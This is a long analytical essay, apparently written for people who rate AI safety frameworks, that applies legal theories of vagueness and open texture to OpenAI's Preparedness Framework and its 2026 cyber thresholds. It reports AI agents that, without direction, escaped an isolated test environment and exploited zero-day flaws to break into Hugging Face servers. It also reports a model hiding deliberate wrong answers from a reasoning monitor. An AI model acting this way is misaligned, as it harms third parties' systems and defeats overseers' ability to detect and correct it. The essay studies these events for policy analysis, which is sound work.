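Jeremy Waldron calls a term "contestable" when its users agree that it expresses a standard but disagree about what the standard is. His *Vagueness in law and language* (1994) is about the problems of meaning that American lawyers associate with the doctrine that a law can be void for vagueness. Contestable terms are easy to find in safety frameworks, and "sufficient" is one of them. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests that try to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. One reviewer might call safeguards that rely partly on that refusal rate sufficient, because the improvement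 is large and other filters catch much of the rest. Another might call them insufficient, because the model did not refuse about one request in 12 and an attacker can keep trying. The two reviewers agree on the number and on what "sufficient" means in English, but disagree about how much risk is acceptable. OpenAI made the judgement itself, saying it believed the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk.

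Endicott regards contestability as a form of vagueness, because if informed people can reasonably disagree about a case, someone could reasonably be in doubt about it. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin denied this, arguing that such disputes are typically about "pivotal" cases, which each side thinks are clear. Whoever is right, a rater can use Dworkin's observation as a rough test. Both sides of a dispute over degree will usually admit that the case is close, so if each side is confident, they probably have different standards.

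Lawmakers often choose evaluative terms on purpose. Marmor's examples include an American tax on earnings that companies retain beyond "the reasonable needs of the business". He also notes that the vaguer such a rule is, the more useful it is to have information for predicting court decisions, and that large corporations frequently in court tend to have more of it than ordinary citizens. The imbalance is greater with a safety framework, because the developer holds most of the information and also makes the decision.

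### Does a borderline case have a right answer?

Endicott argues that in some borderline cases the law gives no answer, so the judge cannot decide merely by applying it. He develops the argument in *Vagueness in Law* (2000), where he treats resolving such disputes as a separate duty of judges. Many legal theorists accept that words have borderline cases but think the law has other resources for dealing with them. Endicott usually replies that those resources are vague too.

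Dworkin proposed one such resource. Suppose a statute makes "sacrilegious" contracts invalid, and a borderline contract comes to court. Judges could follow a rule of treating a contract as not sacrilegious unless the statement "this contract is sacrilegious" is true. The borderline contract is then valid, and there is no gap. An obvious objection is that judges may be unsure whether the contract is a borderline case or a clear one. Dworkin answered that his opponents had defined a borderline statement as neither true nor false, so the statement is not true and the rule applies.

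Endicott thinks this defeats only a careless version of the opposing view, which says that calling a borderline contract sacrilegious is neither true nor false. A cry of "Help!" is also neither true nor false, but nobody wonders which it is, whereas people do wonder whether a borderline contract is sacrilegious. It is better to say that the answer is unclear. Under Dworkin's rule, judges then treat a contract as valid when a competent and informed speaker would doubt that it is sacrilegious. Because there is no sharp line where such doubts begin, the rule leaves fewer unclear cases but does not remove them all.

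Dworkin's deeper reply was that the law consists of more than the wording of statutes. Judges, he thought, must find the interpretation that puts a community's whole legal practice in its best light, and this will almost always favour one side. Whatever its merits for an old legal system, the reply seems weak for a safety framework, which has no centuries of decided cases to draw on.

Epistemicists, such as Sorensen and Timothy Williamson, think vague words have sharp boundaries, so they reject premise (2) of the sorites argument as false. On their view, every borderline case has a right answer, but nobody can know it. For example, there is an exact minute at which a target stops being hardened. Sorensen concluded that judges who rule on absolute borderline cases have to be insincere, because they assert what they cannot know. Lanius replies that a verdict is more than an assertion, since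 it also declares someone guilty or liable and sometimes makes new law. According to Lanius, exceptionally few philosophers have accepted epistemicism.

A rater may not need to decide which theory of vagueness is correct before scoring a framework. Silk quotes the philosopher Stephen Schiffer, who worked out his own theory of vagueness and then concluded that such theories "have nothing to offer jurisprudential concerns about vagueness". Marmor thinks the choice of theory mostly makes no difference in law, and Silk defends a similar view in detail.

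Silk disputes an argument by Scott Soames about a sign that bans vehicles from a park. If "vehicle" is undefined for skateboards, a judge can consult the purpose of the ban, and forbid skateboards if the aim was to prevent accidents but allow them if it was to reduce pollution. Soames claimed that an epistemicist judge cannot do this and has to guess on which side of the hidden line skateboards fall. Silk answers that the location of the line may depend on why the lawmakers used the word, so the epistemicist also has reason to look at the purpose. He adds that someone who rejects hidden lines can still hold that legal practice requires judges to proceed as if each statute had one definite meaning. And if unpredictable rulings damage public trust in the courts, they will do so whether the law had no answer or had one that nobody could know.

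Silk's conclusion seems to apply to safety frameworks too. Even if there is an exact minimum number of systems that counts as "many", no outsider can know it, so the company has as much discretion as it would if no such number existed. A rater can therefore set aside whether the number exists and record how wide the range of borderline cases is, who decides them, and whether the framework includes a rule for what to do when in doubt.

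### Was the Hugging Face model Critical?

OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity has been the most closely watched vague term in any framework. A model meets it by satisfying either of two conditions. The exploit condition requires the model to develop, with no human stepping in, working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about). The exploits must be "of all severity levels", and the model must find them in "many hardened real-world critical systems". The attack condition requires the model to devise and carry out novel cyberattack strategies against hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

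After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, several outsiders told Nolan that the threshold appeared to have been crossed. Nathan Calvin of Encode said "it looks awfully like" the internally deployed model met the criteria. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project thought it did on a plain reading, since the model had worked on its own over a weekend and chained several zero-day exploits. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said that if this was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. OpenAI did not answer when Nolan asked whether the models met the threshold. Three days after the article, OpenAI (2026) said in an update to its incident statement that it would take the matter to its Safety Advisory Group and a board committee under the Preparedness Framework after completing its review.

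Some parts of the exploit condition were hardly in doubt. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 2026) described the agents' conduct as dangerous actions "that no human directed". The agents had used zero-day flaws in Artifactory, which OpenAI used to install software packages, and in Hugging Face's own systems.

"Many" is harder to apply because one must first decide what to count. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) cites OpenAI's technical report, according to which the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face production servers and gained root access (full control) on at least one. Forty-one is surely many if each server counts as a system. But the servers all belonged to one company, and an intruder who gets into one server can often reach its neighbours without finding a new flaw. If we count operators instead, there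 are only three, since the agents exploited systems at Hugging Face, at a customer of the cloud platform Modal, and at OpenAI itself.

It was also debatable whether the systems were "hardened" and "critical". OpenAI had called its own test environment highly isolated, and the agents got out of it. At Hugging Face, however, they started with 14 user credentials publicly exposed online, which one would not expect of a hardened target. A platform for sharing AI models is important to many companies, but not critical in the way a power grid is.

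Johnston himself pointed out another weakness in the case for Critical. The exploit condition mentions exploits "of all severity levels", and the ones used against Hugging Face might not have been severe enough. The model might have to show that it could take over the kernel, the core of a computer's operating system. The condition includes no scale of severity, so it is unclear what counts as covering all levels.

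The attack condition contains neither "many" nor "of all severity levels", and those who thought the model was Critical were on firmer ground there. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. They chose it while looking for answers to a test, and found their own way in. OpenAI's July statement said that the incident showed advanced models could find and exploit "novel attack paths in real-world systems", which is close to the wording of the condition. Someone who wanted to deny that the model was Critical would have had to rely mostly on "hardened". (There is also the question whether a group of cooperating agents counts as "the model", which is a matter of open texture.)

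OpenAI does not appear to have published a finding on the internal research model that led the attack. It evidently had not designated that model as Critical, since Astra was the first model to receive that label. The label might have changed little for the research model itself, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted in July, but that depends on what the framework's duty to halt further development required.

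### How the judgement on Astra moved

Astra took no part in the attack on Hugging Face. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. OpenAI based this on internal evaluations from the preceding few days and on expert assessments, but gave no scores. On September 1, OpenAI announced that Astra met the threshold.

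The threshold's wording stayed the same between the two announcements while the evidence grew. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks on known flaws. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the process found and used two previously unknown flaws. In assessments led by human experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer. It then combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain root access from an ordinary user account.

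With this evidence, Astra was no longer a borderline case on either "hardened" or severity, although the Hugging Face model arguably was. Modern browsers and operating systems are among the clearest examples of hardened software, and full control of an operating system is close to what Johnston had suggested a severe exploit might look like.

It did less to clarify what counts as "many". OpenAI described successful attacks on V8, an unnamed browser and an unnamed operating system. It may have reasoned that an exploit for a popular browser works on every computer that runs it, in which case the answer would again depend on what one counts. Or it may have treated the three as a sample of what Astra could do elsewhere. OpenAI did not say which reasoning it used or how many systems would have been enough.

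OpenAI's summary of the threshold was also looser than the threshold. The September announcement replaces "without human intervention" with "without a person guiding each step", which would allow a person to guide some steps. It also drops the word "critical" from the description of the systems and adds the phrase "with the right tools and access". Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research, used nearly the same words with reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. Here the looser wording favoured caution because it made the threshold easier to meet. But a developer could also restate a vague term more strictly to avoid applying it, so a rater should compare each finding with the framework's own words.

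### The "cannot rule out" rule

In August OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and this was enough for it to act without settling the question. It tightened security, paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new controls, and began monitoring all agentic use of the model for risky actions. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, it also said it would slow development until the right safeguards were in place. OpenAI had taken the same approach to GPT-5.3-Codex's cybersecurity skills in February.

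A "cannot rule out" rule reverses Dworkin's. Dworkin would have judges treat a contract as not sacrilegious unless it is true that it is, whereas the developer treats a model as above the threshold unless it is clearly not. Both rules assign the doubtful cases to one side in advance without changing what the vague word means, so "many" and "hardened" had the same borderline cases after August 7 as before. *Vagueness, interpretation, and the law* (2009), a paper in *Legal Theory*, argues that whenever judges decide a borderline case, they likewise apply the law without changing its meaning. If so, even the September finding did not make "many" more precise for the next model.

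The rule works for both relative and absolute borderline cases. The doubt about Astra in August was mainly relative, and a few more weeks of testing removed it. If Astra had been an absolute borderline case, with experts still unsure how to classify it after every test, the precautions would have stayed in place. Without the rule, OpenAI would have had to choose a classification, and a company with a product to release has an obvious reason to choose the lower one.

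The sorites argument applies to "cannot rule out" as well. If a developer can rule out Critical capability for one model, it can presumably do so for a very slightly better one, and no particular improvement seems to make the difference. But the rule leads people to argue about weaker models that are almost clearly safe, rather than models that are almost clearly dangerous, so a mistake should do less harm. It also means that some models will get precautions they did not need.

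It also matters who applies the rule, and to what. OpenAI announced its doubt about Astra the day after forming it, but never said whether it could rule out Critical capability in the model that broke into Hugging Face. From the published facts, it is hard to see how OpenAI could have ruled it out. It was just as selective in February, when it did not extend the rule to GPT-5.3-Codex's autonomy. A developer that can choose when to apply the rule keeps most of the discretion the rule was supposed to remove.

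Some theorists have argued that a plaintiff with a borderline case must lose, because a plaintiff has to have a case. Endicott replies that a legal system in which unclear cases go against the plaintiff has an extra rule, which somebody had to add. Similarly, a threshold that applies when a model "can" do something does not automatically apply when the model might be able to do it. Raters should therefore check whether a framework contains a rule for borderline cases and which terms it covers, and should not assume one where the text has none.

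## Finding generality: broad terms that many actions satisfy

In *What Vagueness and Inconsistency Tell Us About Interpretation*, Soames (2010) describes signing up for insurance at work. A benefits officer asked whether he had children young enough to go on his policy, and he answered that he had two, both over 21. "That's too vague," she said. The insurer accepted some children up to their 26th birthday, so she needed to know his children's ages.

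Neither child was a borderline case, so a "cannot rule out" rule would not have helped the officer. "Over 21" is equally true of a 22-year-old and a 40-year-old, only the younger of whom the policy could cover. Soames calls his answer vague in the ordinary sense, meaning that it gave too little information for the purpose of the conversation. It was hardly vague in the philosopher's sense, because to find a borderline case he has to imagine someone born exactly 21 years earlier and consider time zones.

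An answer can also be vague in the philosopher's sense and still be specific enough to use. If Soames had said that his children were toddlers, the officer could have enrolled them at once, although "toddler" has borderline cases. If he had told a computer that each child was at least a certain number of nanoseconds old, the answer would have been perfectly precise but as useless as "over 21". A safety commitment that includes a number can therefore still be too general.

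"Over 21" is general, since it clearly covers many ages without choosing among them.

### The test

Philosophers have not always distinguished generality from vagueness. In a 1923 lecture on vagueness, Bertrand Russell said that a small-scale map is usually vaguer than a large-scale one, because it leaves out the bends in the roads and so fits several slightly different routes. Max Black objected in 1937 that Russell had confused vagueness with generality. "Chair" applies to armchairs, kitchen chairs and dentists' chairs, but that variety only makes the word general. To show that it is also vague, Black imagined a museum with a long line of exhibits, running from a Chippendale chair to a lump of wood, in which each object differs so little from the next that no visitor could say where the chairs stop.

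The test for generality is to describe two very different cases and ask whether both clearly fall under the term in the same sense. If a reader who knows all the facts is unsure whether the term applies to one of them, the term is vague for that case. If the term covers both cases only in different senses, it is ambiguous.

For models at the Critical level in biology, OpenAI promises to "contribute towards improved public policy and pandemic preparedness". A company that helped a health ministry write a two-page guideline would have contributed, and so would one that spent $200 million on vaccine factories. Both clearly count, and it is natural to say "both companies contributed to pandemic preparedness", so "contribute" has the same sense in both cases.

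Almost every word covers cases that differ from one another. "Model", for example, covers systems of every size. A rater who marked every such word would mark nearly the whole document. The generality of a term matters when the difference between the cases bears on something the reader needs to know, and as Soames points out, that varies from one inquiry to the next. He borrows an example from Endicott, a British statute of 1933 that makes it an offence to neglect a child in a way likely to cause unnecessary suffering. The statute defines a child or young person as anyone under sixteen. That definition is all a court needs to decide whether the law protects a particular teenager, but it is little help to a parent deciding whether a child is old enough to stay at home alone for an evening, because it covers both a baby and a 15-year-old.

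A rater should therefore write down what they want to find out before applying the test. "Implement security controls" is specific enough to show that a developer has promised some security, but far too general to show whether a foreign intelligence service could steal the model.

### Why the position of a broad term matters

A broad term can make a commitment stricter or looser. Suppose a developer promises, "We will not deploy any model until we have implemented safeguards." The broad term "any model" makes the promise stricter, because narrowing it to "any coding model" would let the developer release all other models without safeguards. The broad term "safeguards" makes the promise looser, because the developer can keep it using safeguards that no outside laboratory has tested.

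An easy way to check whether a broad term makes a promise stronger or weaker is to write a broad and a narrow version and see which implies the other. The version that implies the other is stronger. "We will deploy no models" implies "we will deploy no coding models", so the broad version is stronger. But "we will implement tested safeguards" implies "we will implement safeguards", so in this case the narrow version is stronger.

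Broad wording makes a trigger stricter, just as it does a prohibition, because the duty applies more often when the trigger describes more models. OpenAI applies its framework to "any new or updated deployment" with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that its existing safeguards don't address, and the breadth of "deployment" makes it harder for a release to escape review. A general duty, however, lets the developer pick the cheapest action that qualifies. A company that commits to implementing safeguards could do so by blocking requests that contain any of twenty listed words, or by paying staff to vet each customer.

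Some broad terms make a duty stricter rather than looser, though. A duty to "test every model" becomes more demanding as "model" gets broader. A prohibition can also contain a loose term after "until" or "unless", like "safeguards" in the example above. A rater has to mark each term separately, since the same sentence can contain some broad terms that restrict the developer and others that give it more leeway.

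OpenAI's High standard for misuse says that safeguards should "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that this sounds like the right requirement for a model at any dangerous level of capability, so it hardly distinguishes the High standard from any other. The phrase's breadth leaves a developer free to choose among safeguards, which is a separate problem from its vagueness about how much is sufficient. Even two people who agreed on an acceptable level of risk could not tell from the phrase which safeguards a developer had to build.

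### Leaving the detail for later

Drafters often choose a general term because they expect someone else to know more later. A developer writing in 2025 could not have described the best defences against a model of 2027. It could still use general wording to delegate the choice of defences, by saying who would make it and by when. If drafters don't specify this, the detail is left to whoever applies the text. Soames notes that with statutes this is usually the police, agencies and courts. He thinks they should base their decisions on principles they can state and justify, and defer to what the legislature was trying to do.

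OpenAI's procedure for High models is a fairly complete delegation, though it has the obvious weakness that OpenAI delegates to itself. For each safeguard it picks, the company sets a method of measurement and an "efficacy threshold" that the safeguard must reach. The results go into a Safeguards Report, which the Safety Advisory Group assesses before deployment. OpenAI lists possible safeguards but says the list is illustrative, not a definitive checklist. The procedure therefore leaves the content open but fixes the deciding body, the deadline and the document.

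Other companies also put off the detail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the frameworks of the 12 companies that had published one after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the highest was 34%. Companies tended to commit to "developing" mitigations without specifying them in advance.

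Their detailed findings suggest that companies describe their safeguards less specifically as the danger rises. OpenAI described the security measures for High models in detail, but not those for Critical ones. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, defined its safeguards against misuse for three capability levels but not for the fourth. Anthropic detailed the safeguards for its second level, but for its third it mostly described intended outcomes. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, xAI and Cohere listed measures such as refusing harmful requests without saying which applied at which level. No company set a measurable pass mark for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions).

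The evaluators read only the frameworks, so a company got no credit for detail that it kept internal or published elsewhere. Anthropic has also replaced the version they scored. The evaluators worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that helped write G42's framework, though this matters little for the pattern across the other eleven frameworks.

Stelling and colleagues accept that leaving things open may be pragmatic while the technology is uncertain. That seems right, since a developer that fixed its safeguards years ahead might choose the wrong ones. But a developer that waits will probably write the missing standard when it already has a powerful model whose release schedule depends on what the standard requires.

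### The clause on halting development

OpenAI's framework contains a commitment of this sort. When a model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the company must "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 50% for its policy on stopping development, the joint highest mark, but noted that it had not addressed withdrawing a model already in use. Astra brought the clause into use about eight months later.

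The clause contains both sorts of breadth. "Halt" makes it a prohibition, so the wide meaning of "development" should make it stricter. "Safeguards" and "standard" come after "until", so their wide meanings make the halt easier to end. The words leave at least four things to OpenAI's choice:

- **Which model.** OpenAI does not say whose development must halt. It could mean the model that crossed the threshold, later versions of that model, or everything the company is training. (This is closer to ambiguity than to generality, since the readings are separate.)
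- **Which work.** A three-hour experiment and a training run lasting months both develop a model. Testing it, or using it to write code for its successor, may count as well.
- **How detailed a specification.** A two-page list of controls specifies safeguards, and so does a 300-page engineering manual.
- **Which standard.** OpenAI wrote "a Critical standard", but its framework gave the details of a High standard only. The company would have to write the standard that its own safeguards then had to meet.

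The wording may be looser for cybersecurity than for biology and self-improvement. In the rows for those two, OpenAI has to specify the safeguards and security controls themselves. The cybersecurity row adds the word "standards", which could mean that OpenAI only has to specify what the controls must achieve. The extra word may be a drafting mistake.

In July, it would have mattered which models the halt covers. OpenAI had already deactivated the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face, so labeling that model Critical would have made a difference only if the halt covers everything in training. In that case, OpenAI would have had to stop work on Astra as well.

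### The pauses of August 2026

OpenAI paused much of its work that summer, but never all of it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) gives the fullest account. Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts) on its latest models intended for deployment.

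OpenAI paused part of its work on Astra on August 7 because of doubt about the model. The company said it was acting "so that further development of this model happens safely and securely". The framework uses the same phrase, "further development", for what OpenAI must halt.

By August 18, some Astra training and evaluation was running under the new controls. A significant number of workloads were still on hold, as was the largest planned reinforcement learning run, but smaller-scale training continued. The controls were fairly specific. OpenAI required stronger isolation for any work that executed model-written code. If monitors flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. The monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

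OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28 and declared Astra Critical on September 1. Two days later it released the model.

Journalists described the underlying commitment in different ways. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described the framework as a promise to pause model development at the Critical threshold, whereas Axios had written only of slowing it. The industry's own word was "pacing". Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this word "more anodyne" and observed that OpenAI and Anthropic were both taking precautions but neither was stopping. "Pacing" is about as general as a word for this can be, since it covers both stopping development for a year and delaying a single run by a week.

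### Did OpenAI keep its commitment?

OpenAI met its commitment if the duty to halt begins only when it formally finds that a model is Critical. The new controls were in place by September 1, so on this reading no halt was required and the August pauses were voluntary. The framework gives this reading some support, because the Safety Advisory Group is responsible for determining whether a model has crossed a threshold. But the threshold is defined by what a model "can" do, and Astra could presumably do in early August much of what OpenAI reported at the start of September. If the duty began only with a formal finding, a developer could keep training a dangerous model for as long as testing continued.

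OpenAI also has a defence if the halt began on August 7. The company announced a list of controls that day, including isolated test environments, restricted network access and encryption of the model's weights. The clause requires OpenAI to have specified safeguards but does not mention installing them. If that list was a sufficient specification, the halt was over within hours, and OpenAI went further than the clause required by keeping each piece of work on hold until it met the controls.

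This defence relies on "specified" being easy to satisfy. On August 18 OpenAI wrote that it had defined its stronger requirements in the weeks since the attack, so it is unclear how much of the specification existed on August 7. It also did not call either set of controls a Critical standard. It came closest on September 1, four days after the large run began, when it wrote that its safeguards must "robustly prevent" malicious use of Astra for serious cyberattacks, and must rapidly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes on its own.

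Smaller training runs seem to count as "further development", since "We halted further development of Astra and went on training it at a smaller scale" sounds like a contradiction. Another defence might be that the phrase means only large runs that make a model much more capable, so the partial pause was itself a halt. The framework does tell the Safety Advisory Group to recommend actions that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", but that is a general instruction about recommendations, while the clause on Critical models is specific.

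If Astra was already Critical in early August and OpenAI finished specifying the safeguards only later that month, OpenAI broke its commitment. Every Astra training run in between would then be a breach, however well OpenAI guarded it. If the halt extends to other models, any other frontier training in that period would also be a breach.

The partial pause is hard to reconcile with the word "halt", but "specified" is so easy to satisfy that OpenAI probably complied with the clause as worded. This is uncertain because OpenAI does not appear to have said whether it thought a halt applied or, if so, when it began and ended. Its conduct better fits its separate commitment to sufficiently minimise the risks of Critical models during development. That commitment allows work to continue if it is safe enough, which is roughly how OpenAI decided what to pause.

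OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how much depended on the missing standard. When testers told Astra to get questions wrong on purpose and hide that it was doing so, a monitor that read only the model's written reasoning caught it less than 11% of the time, though the same monitor caught GPT-5.6 Sol nearly every time. A strict Critical standard might have required OpenAI to fix this before release. A more lenient one might have accepted it, since OpenAI saw much less misbehaviour from Astra when nobody had asked for it and, in another test, a monitor that could also see the model's actions caught every successful attack on a decoy target. Both would clearly count as "a Critical standard". On the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, OpenAI's leadership found the safeguards sufficient and published a summary of the internal report behind the decision.

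In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, which would have been the natural time to write the standard. On August 18, 2026, eleven days after it could no longer rule out that Astra was Critical, OpenAI still described the revision as future work.

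## Finding open texture: cases nobody foresaw when the text was written

In April 2025 OpenAI knew that it had not yet written a Critical standard, but drafters can also leave a question open without knowing it. This happens when a word that has never caused trouble has to be applied to a case they did not imagine. The philosopher Simon Blackburn's example is "mother". Until recently, the woman whose egg became a child was also the woman who gave birth to it. Once doctors could move an embryo from one woman to another, two women could each claim to be the child's mother, and people's earlier use of the word did not settle which of them was.

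### Waismann's cat and his gold

Friedrich Waismann introduced the term "open texture" in his 1945 paper "Verifiability". He had belonged to the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers who held that a sentence is meaningful only if there is some way to verify it. *Closing In on Open Texture* (Thornton, 2023) describes how Waismann used the idea against this theory.

Suppose someone says that there is a cat next door, then goes to check and sees it, strokes it and hears it purr. Waismann asked what she should say if the animal later grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after dying. She could call it a cat with extraordinary properties or a member of a new species. People learned to use the word "cat" for animals that do neither, so their usage supports neither answer. She could adopt a rule for cats that revive, but she could never list every other strange possibility. Her observations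 therefore can't completely verify that there is a cat next door.

"Gold" seems safer because scientists can define it, for example by the characteristic lines in its spectrum. Waismann imagined a substance that looked like gold and passed every chemical test for it, but emitted a new kind of radiation. He accepted that such things do not happen, but they might, and that was enough for his argument. When we define gold, we distinguish it from the other metals we know about, and we do not notice the directions in which we have left the definition unlimited.

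Waismann contrasted "gold" with "heap" and "pink", which people already apply in a fluctuating way. "Vagueness can be remedied by giving more accurate rules, open texture cannot," he wrote, in a passage Shapiro and Roberts quote in *Open Texture and Analyticity* (2019). They explain the difference with "tall". If we agree to call a man tall when he is at least 1.835 metres, we remove most of the doubt, because we knew which heights were doubtful. With open texture, we don't know where the doubt will come from. In the invented audit commitment, the company could replace "a large share" with "30 or more of the 50 problems". It couldn't have made "a model" precise in the same way, because nobody yet knew that teams of models would put the term's meaning in doubt.

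Many philosophers would now dispute the example of gold. On a view associated with Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke, "gold" refers to whatever has the same underlying nature as ordinary samples of gold, which scientists can discover. If that nature is having atomic number 79, the new radiation doesn't leave it open whether the substance is gold. Shapiro and Roberts neither endorse nor reject this view, but they find open texture intuitively plausible for words for things people make, such as "car" and "table". "Model", "deployment" and "safeguard" seem to belong in this group, since scientists won't discover an underlying nature that settles what counts as deployment.

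### Hart's vehicles in the park

H. L. A. Hart borrowed the term for legal theory in *The Concept of Law* (1961). His example was a rule banning vehicles from a park. An ordinary car is plainly a vehicle, but roller skates and toy cars are harder to classify. Roller skates make some noise and can endanger people, as cars do, but they are small and do not pollute the air. Hart said that a rule has a core of clear cases and a "penumbra", or fringe, in which there are reasons both for and against applying it.

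He gave two causes for this. Lawmakers cannot foresee every object that someone will bring into the park, and their aims are partly unsettled. They had cars in mind when they decided that peace in the park was worth protecting, and they never considered whether it was worth more than a child's enjoyment of an electric toy car. When the toy car arrives, someone has to choose between those interests, and the choice helps to settle what "vehicle" means in this rule. Hart saw an advantage in leaving such choices open, because people can then apply a rule sensibly to problems its authors did not foresee.

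The second cause limits how much a rater can learn by asking what the drafters intended, because even a complete record of their discussions will not contain a decision they never made.

Lon Fuller, who debated Hart in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1958, thought even the core was insecure. According to Schauer's *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (2008), Fuller argued by counterexample that a rule's language could never determine a legal outcome by itself. He imagined patriots who want to mount a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it would be odd to think the ban was aimed at memorials.

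Fuller's truck raises a different problem from the toy car, because people agree that the word applies to the truck but doubt whether the rule should. Hart thought that legal rules necessarily have exceptions that nobody can list in advance, a property that philosophers call defeasibility. Schauer (2011), in *On the Open Texture of Law*, argues that Hart was mistaken and that law does not necessarily have an open texture beyond that of its language. If Schauer is right, a safety framework does not automatically contain unwritten exceptions. A developer that says a clearly worded duty was never meant for its latest model is asking for an exception, and a rater should not record this as open texture.

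### A claim about rules or about language?

Bix (1991), in *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language*, argues that Hart and Waismann were writing about different things. Waismann's cases are events nobody expects, such as a cat growing to a gigantic size. Hart's lawmakers could easily have imagined a skateboard in the park but happened to be thinking about cars.

Bix also points out that people tolerate loose usage in conversation. If a friend in the park points at a toy car and mentions "that vehicle", her companion may find this quaint but will understand her, and neither has to decide where the limits of "vehicle" lie. A rule is meant to guide many people on an indefinite number of occasions, so its exact scope matters. Using a word in a rule can therefore cause difficulty even if the word works perfectly well in conversation.

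Bix reads Hart as making a policy argument for applying rules in a way that leaves room for judgement, rather than proving from the nature of language that judges must have discretion. Hart at times seemed to accept that judges could avoid discretion, for example by attaching fixed conditions to "vehicle" and applying them whatever the result. He thought they shouldn't, because the law could then no longer adapt to changing circumstances.

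If Bix is right, a developer can't excuse its discretion by saying that all language has open texture. It could have adopted a rule that unforeseen cases count as covered until someone outside the company decides otherwise. Such a rule might produce silly results, as Hart feared, but a developer that rejects it is making a policy choice.

Bix also notes that Hart wrote throughout about what "we" do when "we" frame a rule and later meet a case we had not considered, as if the same people made, applied and changed the rule. Bix calls this situation unusual in law, where judges mostly apply rules that others wrote, and also far less troubling. OpenAI is in this situation with its framework. The situation is less troubling when people make a rule for their own benefit, since they can revise their aims as they like. But a developer publishes a framework partly to reassure others, who have no part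 in the choice when a new case appears.

### Is it just potential vagueness?

Waismann described open texture as "something like possibility of vagueness". Ben-Yami, who traces the concept to Wittgenstein's work, thinks Waismann was wrong to see it that way. Thornton accepts that description of Waismann's concept but argues that Hart's version has more in common with ordinary vagueness in law. Legal writers use both versions, often without saying which one they mean. Thornton partly blames the translation of Waismann's German phrase, *Porosität der Begriffe* ("porosity of concepts"). The English leaves out the word "concepts", which made it easier for lawyers to apply the phrase to law itself. Endicott, whom Thornton cites, thinks open texture is irrelevant to law.

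Shapiro and Roberts see no need to decide whether open texture is a kind of vagueness. But a rater needs to tell them apart, because specifying a number can often reduce vagueness but will not help with a case nobody has thought of. The sorites argument helps to distinguish them. We can line up a car, a go-kart, a child's electric car and a toy that fits in a pocket, with many small steps between them, and no step clearly separates the vehicles from the rest. Much of Hart's penumbra is therefore ordinary vagueness. The doubt about which of the two women is the child's mother does not come from a series of small steps like this. It arose because one woman produced the egg and the other gave birth, when the same woman had always done both.

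(Features can also come apart in a word like "religion", but they had done so long before anyone wrote the laws we now have. A drafter who uses "religion" today can see the problem coming.)

### A test for raters

Shapiro and Roberts observe that open texture can become visible when something that speakers took for granted turns out to be false, though they do not claim that every instance works like this. Their observation suggests a test:

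1. Write down what the commitment assumes about the world, looking especially for things that have always gone together.
2. Describe a case in which one of those assumptions is false, in enough detail that no relevant fact is missing.
3. Ask whether the words clearly apply to the case or clearly do not. Either answer means that the case reveals no open texture.
4. If the answer is unclear, look for evidence that the drafters had thought of the case.

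OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement is a good case for trying the test. A model meets one of its two conditions by causing "a generational model improvement", such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeping this up for several months. The wording fits models that come in generations. Suppose a developer stops releasing separate models and improves a single one slightly every night. After half a year it is far better than it was, but no version was a generation ahead of the one before. The words "equivalent progress" help somewhat, because a rater could compare the first version with the last, but it remains unclear which versions to compare and whether hundreds of small steps amount to a generation. The condition therefore has some open texture, which the drafters could have reduced by naming a measure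 of progress.

Step 3 is easy to skip. A bus that runs on hydrogen might have surprised a lawmaker in 1961, but it is clearly a vehicle, so its novelty does not matter. A rater can also find open texture in any word by inventing a strange enough case, so raters should stick to cases that could plausibly occur while the framework is in force. This rules out most of Waismann's examples.

The evidence for step 4 can come from other parts of the framework, earlier versions, other developers' frameworks and research that was public when the drafters wrote. Leaving a case out is some evidence that the drafters did not want the commitment to cover it, but only if they had thought of it. Sometimes drafters fail to foresee a case that they easily could have foreseen, as Hart's lawmakers did with the skateboard. The rater can then fairly criticise the drafting, but cannot treat the omission as a decision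 to exclude the case.

### What counted as "deployment" in July 2026

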